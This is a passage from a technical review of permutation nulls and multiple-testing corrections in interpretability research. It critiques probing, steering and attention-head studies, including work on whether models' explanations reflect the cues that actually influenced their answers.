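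The two restricted shuffles are not interchangeable. Within-document shuffling cannot test whether the neuron responds to news, because every token in a document has the same label. Each shuffle leaves the data unchanged, so the p-value is always 1, however strong the response.

### Nulls for probes and directions

A researcher studying a direction in activation space, such as the one a probe learns, has more choices and can randomise the labels, the direction or the activations.

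| Null | What it keeps | What it destroys | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels shuffled freely | The activations and the number of inputs with each label | Every relation between labels and activations, including those that run through topic or document | The activations carry information related to the label |
| Labels shuffled within groups | Also the labels present in each group | The relation between labels and activations inside a group | The activations carry information about the label beyond the group |
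| Uniformly random directions | The length of the direction | Its relation to the data | The direction differs from an arbitrary one |
| Random directions with the activations' covariance | Also the tendency to lie where activations vary most | Its relation to the label | The direction differs from others along which activations vary |
| Dimensions permuted within each condition | The distances between inputs in the same condition | The alignment of directions between conditions | Different conditions encode a variable in the same direction |

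In *ParaGeo*, Liu, Ou and colleagues (2026) used the second null to study how a speech model represents tone of voice. They had the model speak eight sentences in 80 requested styles, such as high-pitched or hesitant, and kept 590 usable recordings. They then used a simple classifier to identify the style of each recording from examples of the other seven sentences. It was right 9.49% of the time. When they shuffled the style labels within each sentence, accuracy averaged 1.25%, and none of the 1,000 shuffles reached 9.49%.

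Because each sentence keeps its own set of styles, differences between sentences can't explain the result. But this null also destroys the similarity between related styles. The 80 styles belong to 12 families, and a classifier that always recognised the family and guessed within it would score 12/80, or 15%. The 9.49% is therefore good evidence that the model represents something about style, though not that it distinguishes styles within a family. To test for that distinction, the labels could be shuffled only among styles of the same family within each sentence.

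Liu and colleagues also added their style directions to the model's activations to change how it spoke. An automated judge scored the results at 55.4 against ordinary prompting, where 50 means no preference. Random directions of the same length scored 56.0, so there is no sign that the fitted directions mattered. Random directions were a harder null to beat here than in Nadaf's study.

#### Directions shared between conditions

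Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, needed different nulls for different statistics. They gave language models a game in which each nonsense word, such as "baf", has a correct answer of "left" or "right", and all the correct answers swap without warning. A model that has inferred the rule can change all its answers after one mistake. The context is the set of answers that currently applies.

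They first tested whether a probe can read the context from the activations. Shuffled labels are a suitable null for this test. They then tested whether the model encodes context in the same direction across combinations of response and reward. They measured this with a probe's accuracy on combinations it was not trained on, and with the parallelism score, which is the average cosine between the directions from one context to the other.

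Shuffling the labels of individual trials is too lenient a test for the first of these statistics. The activations for one combination form a cluster, and a probe tends to put the whole cluster on the same side, so its accuracy on new combinations can be far from 50% by luck. Shuffling gives trials in the same cluster different labels, which makes the null too narrow. Zeng and Wang instead permute the dimensions of the activations, using a different order for each combination. This keeps the distances within each cluster but removes any direction the combinations share.

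In sessions where the models had inferred the rule, the probe for context scored 0.850 on new pairs of words, and in other sessions it scored 0.754. The parallelism scores were 0.495 and 0.407, respectively. Zeng and Wang required the higher values to exceed both the 95th percentile of the null and the values from the other sessions.

The permuted null may still be too easy to beat. If the real differences between conditions lie in a few dimensions, they will often align by chance, since two random directions typically have a cosine of 0.58 in three dimensions and 0.10 in a hundred. Permuting the dimensions spreads the differences across the whole space, which makes chance alignment look rarer than it is.

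For the comparison between sessions, Zeng and Wang shuffled the labels of whole sessions, which correctly avoids treating trials from one session as independent. But the sessions came from 11 models of different sizes. Larger models inferred the rule more often, and context was easier to read from their activations. Shuffling across all the sessions can make this difference between large and small models look like a link between inference and geometry. Shuffling session labels within each model would be a better test.

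#### Directions fitted to scrambled labels

A direction fitted to shuffled labels can be a much stricter null than a random one. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) studied whether a model's explanation of its answer draws on what caused the answer. Each question came with a sentence claiming that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This cue made three models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to choose that option, although their explanations seldom mentioned the cue.

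Eftekharizadeh fitted directions that encode which option the cue named, whose predictions of the differences between cues had an R² of 0.955 in Llama-3.2-3B. Erasing the relevant direction changed how the explanation began, but only by 0.28% as much as changing the cue itself. In all three repetitions, this effect was larger than that of erasing random directions with the activations' covariance. But directions fitted in the same way to scrambled cue labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. The result therefore failed the criterion Eftekharizadeh had set in advance, that the null must account for clearly less than half of the effect.

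The scrambled null may preserve part of the structure under test. A direction fitted to scrambled labels still combines real differences between cues, and seven options can differ in at most six dimensions. On average, a random direction within those six dimensions has a sixth of its squared length along the correct direction, and more if a few options dominate. A model that used the cue would therefore also respond somewhat to the scrambled direction. Eftekharizadeh appropriately concludes only that the test has not established that the model uses the cue.

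A null for an edit must also match the edit's size. Directions of equal length can remove very different amounts from the activations, because activations have larger components along some directions than others. A smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, did pass Eftekharizadeh's test when the edit replaced the cue's component instead of erasing it. But the edit along the real direction was about three times as large as the edit along the scrambled direction, and about twelve times as large as the one along the covariance-matched direction, so its size could explain its larger effect.

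### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a null for another simpler explanation, that the probe has memorised words. Suppose a probe learns to label each word in a text as a noun, verb or other part of speech. Most English words usually have the same part of speech, so a probe that can tell words apart could memorise each word's usual label.

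A control task tests how well a probe can do by memorising words. It gives each word type a single random label, so "dog" might have label 14 in both the training and the test sentences. Only a probe that memorises these assignments can do well. Shuffling the labels of individual tokens doesn't test this, because "dog" would have one random label in one sentence and another in the next, and memorising words wouldn't help on new text. A control task is equivalent to shuffling whole documents, except that it keeps all occurrences of a word together instead of all tokens of a document.

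Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 95% on the real task and 90% on the control task has a selectivity of 5 points, and one that scores 94% and 65% has a selectivity of 29 points. Hewitt and Liang would trust the second more, despite its lower accuracy.

They tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, and found that popular ones were not selective. Linear probes and small neural networks identified parts of speech about equally well, but the neural networks were much better at the control task. Dropout, a common way to limit memorisation, did little to improve their selectivity. The control task also made it unclear which of ELMo's first two layers represents parts of speech better, because probes on the first were slightly more accurate but considerably less selective than probes on the second.

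Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected to choosing weaker probes for their selectivity. If the aim is to measure how much information the activations contain, the most accurate probe gives the best estimate, because a weaker one misses some of it. Selectivity is useful for claims about how easily a probe can extract a property, but much less useful for claims about whether the activations contain the information.

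Low selectivity is also ambiguous, because it depends on the activations as well as the probe. Activations that identify every word clearly make the control task easier, so selectivity can be low because the network represents words well. Subtracting control-task accuracy also discounts real linguistic knowledge, such as the fact that "dog" is usually a noun.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, kept the control task but replaced accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. Random labels take more bits than real ones, even when a probe can eventually memorise them. Eftekharizadeh applies similar reasoning to edits of the activations, using scrambled directions to measure what the fitting procedure can achieve without the real labels.

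### The case against preserving more

A null that matches more features of the data isn't always better. Elsayed and Cunningham's random tables have the same covariance between neurons as the real data, and so, on average, the same spectrum across neurons. This makes them a good null for claims about dynamics, but they are useless for counting components because no eigenvalue of the real data could stand out from theirs. Column shuffling is the right choice for counting components because it destroys that covariance.

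Choosing which features to preserve is also partly a matter of judgement. If a population of neurons really rotates through a cycle of states, the rotation produces correlations over time. A researcher who considers those correlations a simpler, already known feature will preserve them in the shuffle, which builds part of the rotation into the null. Another researcher, who thinks the rotation causes the correlations, can reasonably object that the test discards some of the evidence for rotation.

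Elaborate nulls are also harder to get right. Okun and colleagues used random data matched to simple statistics of neural firing. *How (not) to assess the importance of correlations* (2013) argues that they never showed directly that these data matched their recordings from the visual cortex, and that their own results for the auditory cortex suggest a mismatch. If a null fails to reproduce the features it is meant to preserve, that failure could explain why the real data differ from it.

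To preserve the autocorrelation of a series exactly, some researchers start from a random series and adjust it until the autocorrelation matches. *Multicanonical MCMC for Sampling Rare Events* (2013) points out that a test needs an unbiased sample of all the series that meet the condition, which a search that stops at the first match doesn't provide. Rotations and shuffles within documents avoid this problem because the researcher can draw each allowed arrangement with equal probability.

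A strict null can reverse the apparent result. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) studied the answers of 20 language models rather than their activations. Each model said whether it could answer a question before attempting it. Moran and Whiting then tested whether the more confident of two models was more likely to be right. The rank correlation between differences in confidence and differences in performance was small, averaging 0.037 on SQuAD, a set of factual questions.

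The observed correlation was higher than under a null that shuffled every model's confidence and performance separately. But it was significantly lower than under a second null, which kept each model's confidence paired with its performance on the same question and shuffled only the questions. It fell below this second null on every benchmark except a mathematical one, where some models were solving the problems before stating their confidence.

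The observed value can fall below the second null without the models knowing less about themselves than chance would allow. This null describes models that can each judge which questions they will get right but that find unrelated questions difficult. Real models mostly find the same questions difficult, so much of what they know cancels when one model's confidence is subtracted from another's, and almost any shared sense of difficulty puts the observed value below the null. The null is good for showing that the models' knowledge is shared, but a model could have some knowledge of its own abilities and still fail to beat it.

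## Nulls for searches over many layers, heads and features

A well-chosen shuffle gives the null distribution for a single test, but researchers usually run many. They probe every layer and report the best, or score every attention head (a unit that moves information between tokens) and discuss the few that stand out. The best result of such a search looks impressive even when the data are noise. Some researchers correct each p-value for the number of tests. Others repeat the whole search on shuffled data and compare the best real result with the best result from each shuffle.

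### How the best chance score grows

Suppose each of M scores follows a standard normal distribution when there is nothing to find. The probability that a given score exceeds t is at most e^(−t²/2), so the probability that any of them does is at most

M × e^(−t²/2).

This bound equals 1 at t = √(2 log M), and the largest score is typically a little below that value. The largest score averages 2.1 for 32 independent scores, 3.2 for 1,000 and 4.1 for 30,000. It grows slowly because the normal tail falls steeply.

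The bound also holds for correlated scores. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, use it to limit the errors in a ranking of attention heads. They estimate each head's contribution from n pairs of prompts. With probability at least 1 − δ, the largest error among M heads is no more than

ν√(2 log(2M/δ) / n),

where ν measures how much a head's contribution varies between pairs. For the 384 heads of Pythia-410M and δ = 0.05, this is 1.6 times the bound for a single head. About 2.6 times as many prompts would make up the difference.

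### The max-statistic procedure

In 1993, Westfall and Young described the standard way to account for a search when computing the null distribution. For a search over layers, the method has four steps.

1. Shuffle the labels once and use the same shuffled labels for every layer.
2. Recompute the score of every layer and record only the largest.
3. Repeat this K times.
4. Compute each real score's p-value from the recorded maxima, using the usual permutation formula.

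Suppose a researcher trains a probe on each of 32 layers to tell true sentences from false ones, then tests the probes on 400 new sentences. Chance accuracy is 50% with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The best probe scores 57%, which has a p-value of 0.0026 on its own. The Bonferroni correction multiplies this by 32 and gives 0.08, so the result is not significant.

But neighbouring layers make nearly the same predictions. If the 32 layers formed eight independent blocks of four identical layers, the largest of the 32 shuffled scores would have the same distribution as the largest of eight independent scores. The maximum would then reach 57% in about 19 of 999 shuffles, for a p-value of 0.02.

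| Rule | Accuracy needed | Chance of any false positive |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 54.1% | 34% |
| Max statistic | 56.2% | 5% |
| Bonferroni | 57.4% | 1.2% |

A layer with a true accuracy of 57.5% would pass about 70% of the time with the max statistic and 52% of the time with Bonferroni. Real layers don't form identical blocks, but the researcher doesn't need to know how they are correlated, because using the same shuffle for every layer preserves the correlation.

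The procedure controls the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive. *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement*, a brain imaging paper, explains that at least one false positive occurs exactly when the largest score exceeds the threshold. If no layer carries the property, the real maximum is exchangeable with the K shuffled maxima, so it exceeds their 95th percentile at most 5% of the time.

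If some layers carry the property, a false positive can only come from the other layers. The shuffled maxima cover all 32 layers, so they are at least as large as the maxima over the layers without the property. This argument requires the scores of the layers without the property to have the same joint distribution before and after shuffling. Meinshausen, Maathuis and Bühlmann (2011), in *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall–Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence*, note that a related condition, subset pivotality, holds when each test uses only the labels and its own variable.

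Meinshausen and colleagues also prove that, as the number of tests grows, the threshold approaches the most lenient one that can be applied to all tests while controlling the error rate. They assume many small independent blocks of tests and few real effects. A chain of 32 correlated layers fits these assumptions poorly, so the theorem is only a rough guide to power here, but the control of false positives doesn't depend on the theorem.

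The max statistic also avoids the many shuffles that Bonferroni needs. It can reach p = 0.05 with 19 shuffles, no matter how many features the researcher tests.

The main weakness of using the maximum score from each shuffle is that a layer with unusually variable null scores can supply most of the maxima and hide real effects in other layers. This happened with similarity scores over pairs of layers. Researchers can standardise each layer's scores first, or record the smallest p-value in each shuffle, as *Permutation inference for the general linear model* describes.

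### Repeating every step that uses the labels

Correcting for multiple tests afterwards works when the tests form a fixed list. It is much harder when the researcher has fitted a direction, tried several cutoffs or built up a set of heads one at a time, because there is no obvious number of tests to correct for. In general, each shuffle should repeat every step that depends on the shuffled labels or scores. A step that doesn't depend on them, such as keeping the 500 most active features, gives the same result in every shuffle and can stay fixed.

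*The Anxiety of Influence* (2026) includes a test whose null ignores how the heads were selected. The study searched GPT-2 small for heads that attend to repeated tokens and found four with selectivity above 30, while the other 140 were at or below 1. This gap is so large that a Bonferroni correction over 144 heads hardly matters. The study also compared the average selectivity of these four heads with that of 10,000 random groups of four, and none matched it. This result was almost guaranteed because the four heads were the highest scorers. Even if the scores were random numbers, the top four would have a higher average than any of the other roughly 17 million possible groups. Further controls showed that one of the four heads attends to all earlier text, repeated or not.

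*Borrowed Geometry* (2026) selected four heads in Gemma 4 31B by switching heads off, and all four ranked in the top 38 of 192 on a measure of text copying (p = 0.0013). The study says it fixed the cutoff of 38 in advance, but the p-value depends on the cutoff. It is 0.012 at a cutoff of 30, where only three of the four heads qualify, and 0.0006 at a cutoff of 31. The study also included these choices in the null by letting each shuffle use the best of three measures and three cutoffs, which raised p from 0.0013 to 0.013.

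That null still treats all 192 heads as interchangeable, although three of the four heads are in the same layer. The test could therefore be detecting only that copying is common in that layer. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) avoids this problem by shuffling labels only within layers, since heads in a layer share their inputs. A test of a claim about a whole layer has to use layers as its units. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) measured 96 heads but only four layers, and gives no p-value for its claim about one of those layers.

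### A fitted direction in the null

*The Granularity Axis* defines a direction as the average activation for 30 macro roles minus the average for 30 micro roles, without using the 15 roles in the middle level. In Qwen3-8B, the rank correlation between the roles' positions along this direction and their five levels is 0.947. The paper holds the direction fixed in one null and rebuilds it in three others, and it reports p-values for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

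| Null | Rank correlation with the levels | Alignment with the first principal component |
|---|---|---|
| Direction fixed, levels shuffled | 1/20,001 and 1/20,001 | Not tested |
| All levels shuffled, direction rebuilt | 0.131 and 0.071 | 0.0011 and 0.0007 |
| Only micro and macro labels shuffled, direction rebuilt | 0.154 and 0.090 | 0.0026 and 0.0016 |
| Direction built from 30 random roles against 30 others | 0.132 and 0.072 | 0.0014 and 0.0011 |

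When the direction is fixed, the shuffled correlations scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.12. But when the direction is built from the labels, pure noise produces a rank correlation of about 0.88. Each role shifts its group's average towards itself, so in thousands of dimensions even noise separates into the two groups, with the middle level between them. The fixed-direction test would therefore make pure noise look like overwhelming evidence of an ordering.

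The numbers don't fit the study's explanation that this selection effect caused the weaker results from the rebuilt nulls. If the study had used the shuffled levels both to build the direction and to score it, the correlation could hardly have exceeded 0.88 by more than a few hundredths and would almost never have reached 0.947, yet 13% of shuffles in Qwen3-8B reached it. The study probably compared the rebuilt directions with the roles' original levels.

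If so, the weak p-values don't count against the ordering. More than half of the variance among the roles in Qwen3-8B lies along one component that follows the levels, and many arbitrary contrasts between roles would pick it up. The alignment with that component is better evidence, because the component is calculated without the labels and the alignment remained significant in every rebuilt null. None of the four nulls supports a separation between the two highest levels.

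### The layer where a property first appears

Researchers often look for the first layer where a property becomes readable. A common rule is to choose the first layer where a probe exceeds its null threshold and stays above it for several consecutive layers. *One Mistake, Three Layers* (Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that this rule can give a layer that is far too early.

Each layer of a transformer makes a small change to the output of the one before, so a chance pattern that lifts one probe above its 5% threshold usually lifts the next one too. If the layers were independent, three given neighbours would all exceed their thresholds by chance one time in 8,000, and a false run of three would appear somewhere in 48 layers about 0.6% of the time. A researcher who shuffles the labels separately for each layer would get roughly this figure and think the rule safer than it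 is.

Using the same shuffled labels at every layer solves this. Each shuffle then produces a curve across the layers, with realistic correlation between neighbouring layers, and the researcher can count how often the rule finds an onset in these null curves. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues did this for Boltz-1, a network that predicts the structures of proteins and the molecules that bind to them. Their probes identified which parts of a protein line a binding pocket. They produced 100 null curves for each of four groups of proteins and compared each curve with thresholds computed from the other 99.

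| Consecutive layers required | Null curves with a false onset |
|---|---|
| 1 | 68–71% |
| 2 | 22–32% |
| 3 | 12–17% |
| 4 | 5–9% |
| 5 | 4–7% |

If layers were independent, the one-layer rule would produce a false onset in 91% of null curves. Correlation between layers lowers this to the observed 70%, the rate expected from about 23 independent layers, but it also makes false runs of three layers more than 20 times as common as they would be with independent layers.

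The five-layer rule was chosen beforehand, using artificial data with a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring layers. When a weak signal began at layer 20, the three-layer rule put the onset at layer 1, while the five-layer rule correctly put it at layer 20. The five-layer estimate was still very uncertain, with an interval running from layer 0 to layer 22. The right number of layers also depends on how strongly neighbouring layers are correlated, so five is not a safe default for other networks.

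With a max statistic, the researcher would not have to choose the run length by its error rate. For each shuffle, they would find the lowest standardised score in every run of three layers and record the highest of these. The threshold would be the 95th percentile of the recorded values across all shuffles. Any such rule still detects a weak signal later than a strong one that begins at the same layer, so two signals that seem to begin at different layers may differ only in strength.

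The choice of rule did not change the main result for Boltz-1. The probes exceeded their thresholds at all 48 layers in all four groups, so the reported onset was always the first layer. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues had planned to compare onsets between groups, but they report that this comparison was uninformative.

### Searching for a set of heads

Li, Khargonekar and Shen's search is too complicated to correct for afterwards. They gave Pythia-410M prompts containing a mixture of 200 Bs and Cs, and measured how the number of Bs shifted its output between two answer words. To find the heads responsible, they ranked all 384, screened the top 192 individually, kept 48, and then added the most useful one at a time to a set of at most 12. The 384 heads can form about 2 × 10¹⁴ different sets of seven alone. Switching off the selected heads removed 66% to 92% of the effect, compared with 2%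 to 7% for random heads from the same layers.

Random heads are a weak control because no search selected them. Li and colleagues therefore also built a selection-matched null. They paired each prompt that has many Bs with one that has few, and each shuffle swapped the labels "many" and "few" within randomly chosen pairs. After each shuffle, they reran the entire search, including the ranking, screening and stopping rule. None of the 99 runs scored as high as the search with the real labels, so p = 0.01, the lowest value possible with 99 shuffles.

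Li and colleagues could run this test for only one of their four ways of ordering the symbols. Random ordering gives many different pairs of prompts, but each of the other orderings, such as all the Bs first, allows only one prompt for each count. Repeating that prompt adds rows but no new pairs to swap. They require at least eight distinct pairs and mark the other three orderings as untestable, which is better than reporting a p-value computed from repeated prompts.

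However, the test provides little evidence about whether these particular heads are special. Its score can't exceed the size of the effect being explained. That effect was about 3.2 with the real labels, but swapping labels at random in 96 pairs would leave an average effect of only about 0.3, so the shuffled searches could not approach the real score of 2.69. Rejecting this null mainly confirms that the number of Bs affects the answer. Running the same search on random subsets of heads would be a better test of localisation.

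Another solution is to test the selected heads on new data, where the search can't have inflated the result. In a separate experiment, the researchers selected eight heads using only symbol prompts, then switched them off while the model judged which of two claims had more supporting reports. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, but only by 0.8 when random heads were switched off. This is stronger evidence that the heads matter, and it didn't require rerunning the search.

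### Accepting some false discoveries

Controlling the family-wise error rate makes sense for a claim about one layer or a few heads. It can be too strict when a researcher screens thousands of features to decide which to study further, because a few false leads do little harm. The researcher can instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the accepted results.

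The usual method, from Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), sorts the M p-values from smallest to largest. It finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most kq/M, where q is the tolerated false discovery rate, and accepts the first k results. Suppose an SAE has 32,768 features, of which 500 respond to sentiment with an effect of four standard deviations. Bonferroni at 5% would find about 125 of them and almost certainly no false ones. With q = 10%, the Benjamini-Hochberg method would find about 420 of them, along with about 45 false ones. The longer list is more useful for a first screening.

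*Mega‐analysis methods in ENIGMA* points out that the method also works with permutation p-values. In this example, the cutoff is about 0.0014, so 999 shuffles per feature would be enough. The standard guarantee may not hold when features are strongly dependent, because it assumes that the tests are independent or positively dependent in a particular way. A version valid under any dependence would make every cutoff here 11 times stricter.

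*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) controls the false discovery rate with knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the features. The copies have the same correlations as the originals but add no information about the label. A regression predicts the label from both originals and copies, and W is the size of a feature's coefficient minus the size of its copy's coefficient. If a feature adds no information about the label, its W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of features with W below −t therefore estimates how many of the features with W above t are false discoveries.

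Enkhbayar applied this to an SAE for Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews and testing the 512 most active of 32,768 features. At a target rate of 10%, the method selected 129 features. Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the tested features carry information about sentiment and 75% do not. The 75% figure doesn't follow, because a feature can miss the cutoff when its effect is weak or when another feature carries the same information.

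The guarantee also may not hold, because it requires copies that match the joint distribution of the real features, and Enkhbayar generated the copies from a normal distribution. SAE features are never negative and often exactly zero, so a normal distribution fits them poorly. One of the strongest selected features, for example, was active on only 5% of sentences. A simulation with realistic features and random labels would show whether the error rate is still close to 10%.

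A list of discoveries may also be too long to localise anything. *Gathered, Not Admitted* calls the correction uninformative because 94 of 96 heads passed at a false discovery rate of 5%. The rate also applies only to the whole list, so if a researcher then selects the five most surprising of 129 features, more than 10% of those five may be false.

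## What beating the null does and does not show

A result that survives a correction for the whole search still supports only the claim that its null contradicts. Sceptics think researchers routinely claim much more. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues make a strong case for this view in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (ICML 2026).

### The sceptics' case

If a method produces a convincing explanation of a network that has learned nothing, its convincing explanations are poor evidence about any network. Méloux and colleagues collect examples of this failure from saliency maps, probes, SAEs, circuits and causal abstraction, so the problem isn't limited to one technique.

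One demonstration uses BERT, a language model from 2018, with random weights. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged the activations over each sentence. Several principal components of these averages correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance in cross-validation.

The salmon is an imperfect comparison. Nothing in its brain responded to the photographs, so a second scan would not have shown the same active voxels. A BERT with random weights still gives each word its own vector, and "awful" is more common in negative reviews, so the probe has probably found a real relation between those vectors and sentiment, but crediting it to training would be a mistake. Correcting for the number of tests removed the salmon's active voxels but would not remove this relation.

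To catch that mistake, Méloux and colleagues repeat the analysis on 20 networks with random weights and compute the usual permutation p-value. They tried this on three probing tasks. For sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none differed significantly from the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers differed significantly. The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's activations on their names. The random versions kept the trained embeddings, which already contained some geographical information, and the trained model clearly outperformed them only in its final layers.

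With 20 random networks, the p-value can't fall below 1/21, or 0.048. A layer therefore passes at the 5% level only if it beats all 20, since a single match raises p to 0.095. This makes the sentiment result weak evidence that BERT learned nothing about sentiment, especially as BERT's advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers. The paper also overstates the protection against false positives when it says that no dead-salmon artefacts can remain after full randomisation, because a 21st random network would beat the other 20 about one time in 21.

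Méloux and colleagues themselves call the removal of such artefacts "a very low bar". They think the deeper problem is that the data often fit more than one explanation. Many probes can fit the same activations equally well, and a network can contain several pathways that could each produce the same behaviour alone. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data would single out one value for it, and most explanations of networks don't meet this condition.

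They propose to treat an explanation as an estimate, like the effect of a drug in a clinical trial. The researcher first fixes which questions about the network the explanation must answer, what form it may take and how to score its errors. A question might be what the model would output with a certain attention head switched off. The error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = average over questions q of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q),

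where D measures how far apart the two answers are. The best explanation has the smallest L. Because other explanations may do almost as well, the researcher should report all those that the data can't rule out instead of only the winner.

This is a sensible standard, but the three experiments test only the comparison with random networks. Reporting the full set of surviving explanations would be much harder. For example, there are about 10²⁴ possible circuits of 20 heads in a model with 144 heads.

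### Four claims that a null can't settle together

Suppose a direction in a model's activations separates true sentences from false ones. A researcher who reports this could be making any of four claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Comparison that bears on it | What a positive result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The separation is not chance | Shuffled labels, restricted where sentences depend on each other | Where the separation comes from |
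| The model learned it in training | The same analysis on networks with random weights | Whether training changed something else, such as the scale of the weights |
| It concerns truth, not a property that accompanies truth | Sentences on which the two properties disagree | Other properties that nobody has considered |
| The model uses it | Editing the activations along the direction, compared with control edits of the same size | Whether other parts of the model do the same job |

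One of these claims can be true even when a claim above it is false. A model can use a distinction it never learned, because even random embeddings differ between "awful" and other words, and later layers can build on that difference. It can also learn to represent a property that has no effect on its output.

Experiments that edit activations also need a null. In the study of cues attributed to an expert, Eftekharizadeh also copied activations from the run in which a model answered a question into the run in which it explained its answer. This moved the explanation by 0.194 on the study's scale, but copying activations from a run with a different cue moved it by 0.189. Nearly all of the effect therefore came from the act of copying, so it is weak evidence that the explanation drew on the cue.

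### A feature label that failed under steering

*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, by Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, shows that a result can beat the null by a very large margin and still establish little. The paper compared feature activations between two groups of Qwen3-1.7B's answers. One group contained answers that used philosophical words in response to introspective questions, such as "what fascinates you?". The other contained answers to practical questions, such as how to make tomato soup. The largest difference in mean activation was 31.55, about 22 times the average shuffled maximum, but it would be surprising if no feature distinguished such different answers.

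The margin is also smaller than it looks, because the model answered each of 40 prompts 100 times and the shuffle treated all the answers as independent. Suppose a feature averages 31.55 on introspective prompts and zero on practical ones. Shuffling individual answers gives the difference between the two averages a standard deviation of about 0.5, while shuffling whole prompts gives about 5. The observed difference would still stand out when whole prompts are shuffled, but by far fewer standard deviations.

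The researchers then named features after the texts that activated them most, and tested the names by steering, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations at every token. These activations had an average length of about 1,577 on the prompts. The researchers labelled feature 26221 "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active on phrases like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". If the direction controls disclaimers, adding more of it should not make them rarer. Each column below covers 96 answers to questions about the model's identity.

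| Amount added | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Disclaimers became rarer in both directions. At +500 the model often wrote in a contemplative voice and described itself as deep in introspection. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the label describes when the feature is normally active, not what the direction does. The second half of the argument is weaker than the first because most of the text at +500 had deteriorated. Only 12 of the 96 answers had no repeated phrases and a normally varied vocabulary, compared with 89 without steering.

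A feature in Gemma-2-2B with a similar label gives cleaner evidence. Subtracting 200 units of its direction reduced disclaimers from 97% to 61% of answers, and the model called itself "we" in all 36 answers, up from 5.6%. The text remained almost as varied as before. The label predicts fewer disclaimers when the feature is suppressed but doesn't predict the switch to "we", which suggests that the label is incomplete rather than wrong.

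The difference of 31.55 belongs to a third feature, number 32345, so the study does not show the same feature beating the null and then failing under steering. The contrast with feature 29108, labelled "philosophy of mind", is more useful. Its difference of 11.87 was also well above the shuffled maxima, 95% of which lay between 0.60 and 3.34, and steering supported its label. Subtracting the direction reduced the share of introspective answers with philosophical words from 93% to 9%. Adding it put such words into 53% to 73% of answers about soup, engines and tyres, though this text was also repetitive. Both features were among the 50 that best distinguished the groups, and steering was needed to tell which label to trust.

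### Correct answers and answers the model believes

A probe that predicts whether a model's answer is correct may be detecting something else, such as whether the model endorses the answer. The two usually agree. If a model endorses 80% of its correct answers and rejects 80% of its wrong ones, a probe that detects only endorsement predicts correctness with 80% accuracy. On 1,000 new answers, that is 19 standard deviations above chance. Shuffling the labels can't show which property the probe detects, because it breaks the labels' relation to both.

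Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, looked for answers where correctness and the model's own judgement disagree. Four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered mathematical questions and questions about which actor played a film role, eight times per question. Lu kept one correct and one wrong answer to each question and asked the model to judge whether each was correct. The study used only confident judgements and took activations from the end of the answer, before the request to judge it.

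A direction for correctness should place correct answers that the model rejects above wrong answers that it endorses. Lu computed the direction the usual way, by subtracting the mean activation for wrong answers from the mean for correct ones, and tested it on the other subject. In all eight combinations of model and subject, it tended to place the endorsed wrong answers higher, with an AUROC between 0.567 and 0.874.

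Lu then tried to separate the two properties by building each direction from comparisons that hold the other constant. The direction for correctness is

½ [(correct, endorsed − wrong, endorsed) + (correct, rejected − wrong, rejected)],

where each term is a mean activation. The direction for self-judgement swaps the roles. On the conflicting answers from the other subject, the self-judgement direction predicted the model's judgement with an AUROC of 0.572 to 0.928. The correctness direction predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.167 to 0.441, which is worse than guessing.

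The gap between the two scores ranged from 0.138 to 0.761. Lu compared each gap with those from 100 shuffles of the labels and 100 pairs of random directions. Both nulls averaged close to zero, and none of their values reached the real gap, so p = 1/101 every time. These nulls test the gap between two explanations, not the accuracy of a correctness probe. They show that the gap is not an accident of the sample, but the evidence about what the direction means comes from the conflicting answers.

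An AUROC far below 0.5 is also informative. In this set, the model endorses the incorrect answers and rejects the correct ones, so an AUROC of 0.222 for correctness is an AUROC of 0.778 for self-judgement. The supposed correctness direction still follows the model's opinion, possibly because a yes-or-no judgement is coarse. Among the answers a model endorses, its confidence may be higher for the correct ones, and that difference would remain in the direction.

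Lu's sample consists of questions for which a model gave both a right and a wrong answer and judged both confidently, so it doesn't show how often ordinary probes are misled. Lu tested only directions built from means, and one of them worked within its own subject, reaching 0.693 for Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics. Self-judgement may itself be a proxy for something else, such as how familiar an answer seems. Lu did not edit the activations, so the study doesn't show whether the models use either direction.

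### Significance and the size of an effect

Lu's smallest and largest gaps have the same p-value, although the largest is more than five times the smallest. A p-value depends on the number of observations and shuffles as well as on the effect, so it is a bad measure of how much an effect matters.

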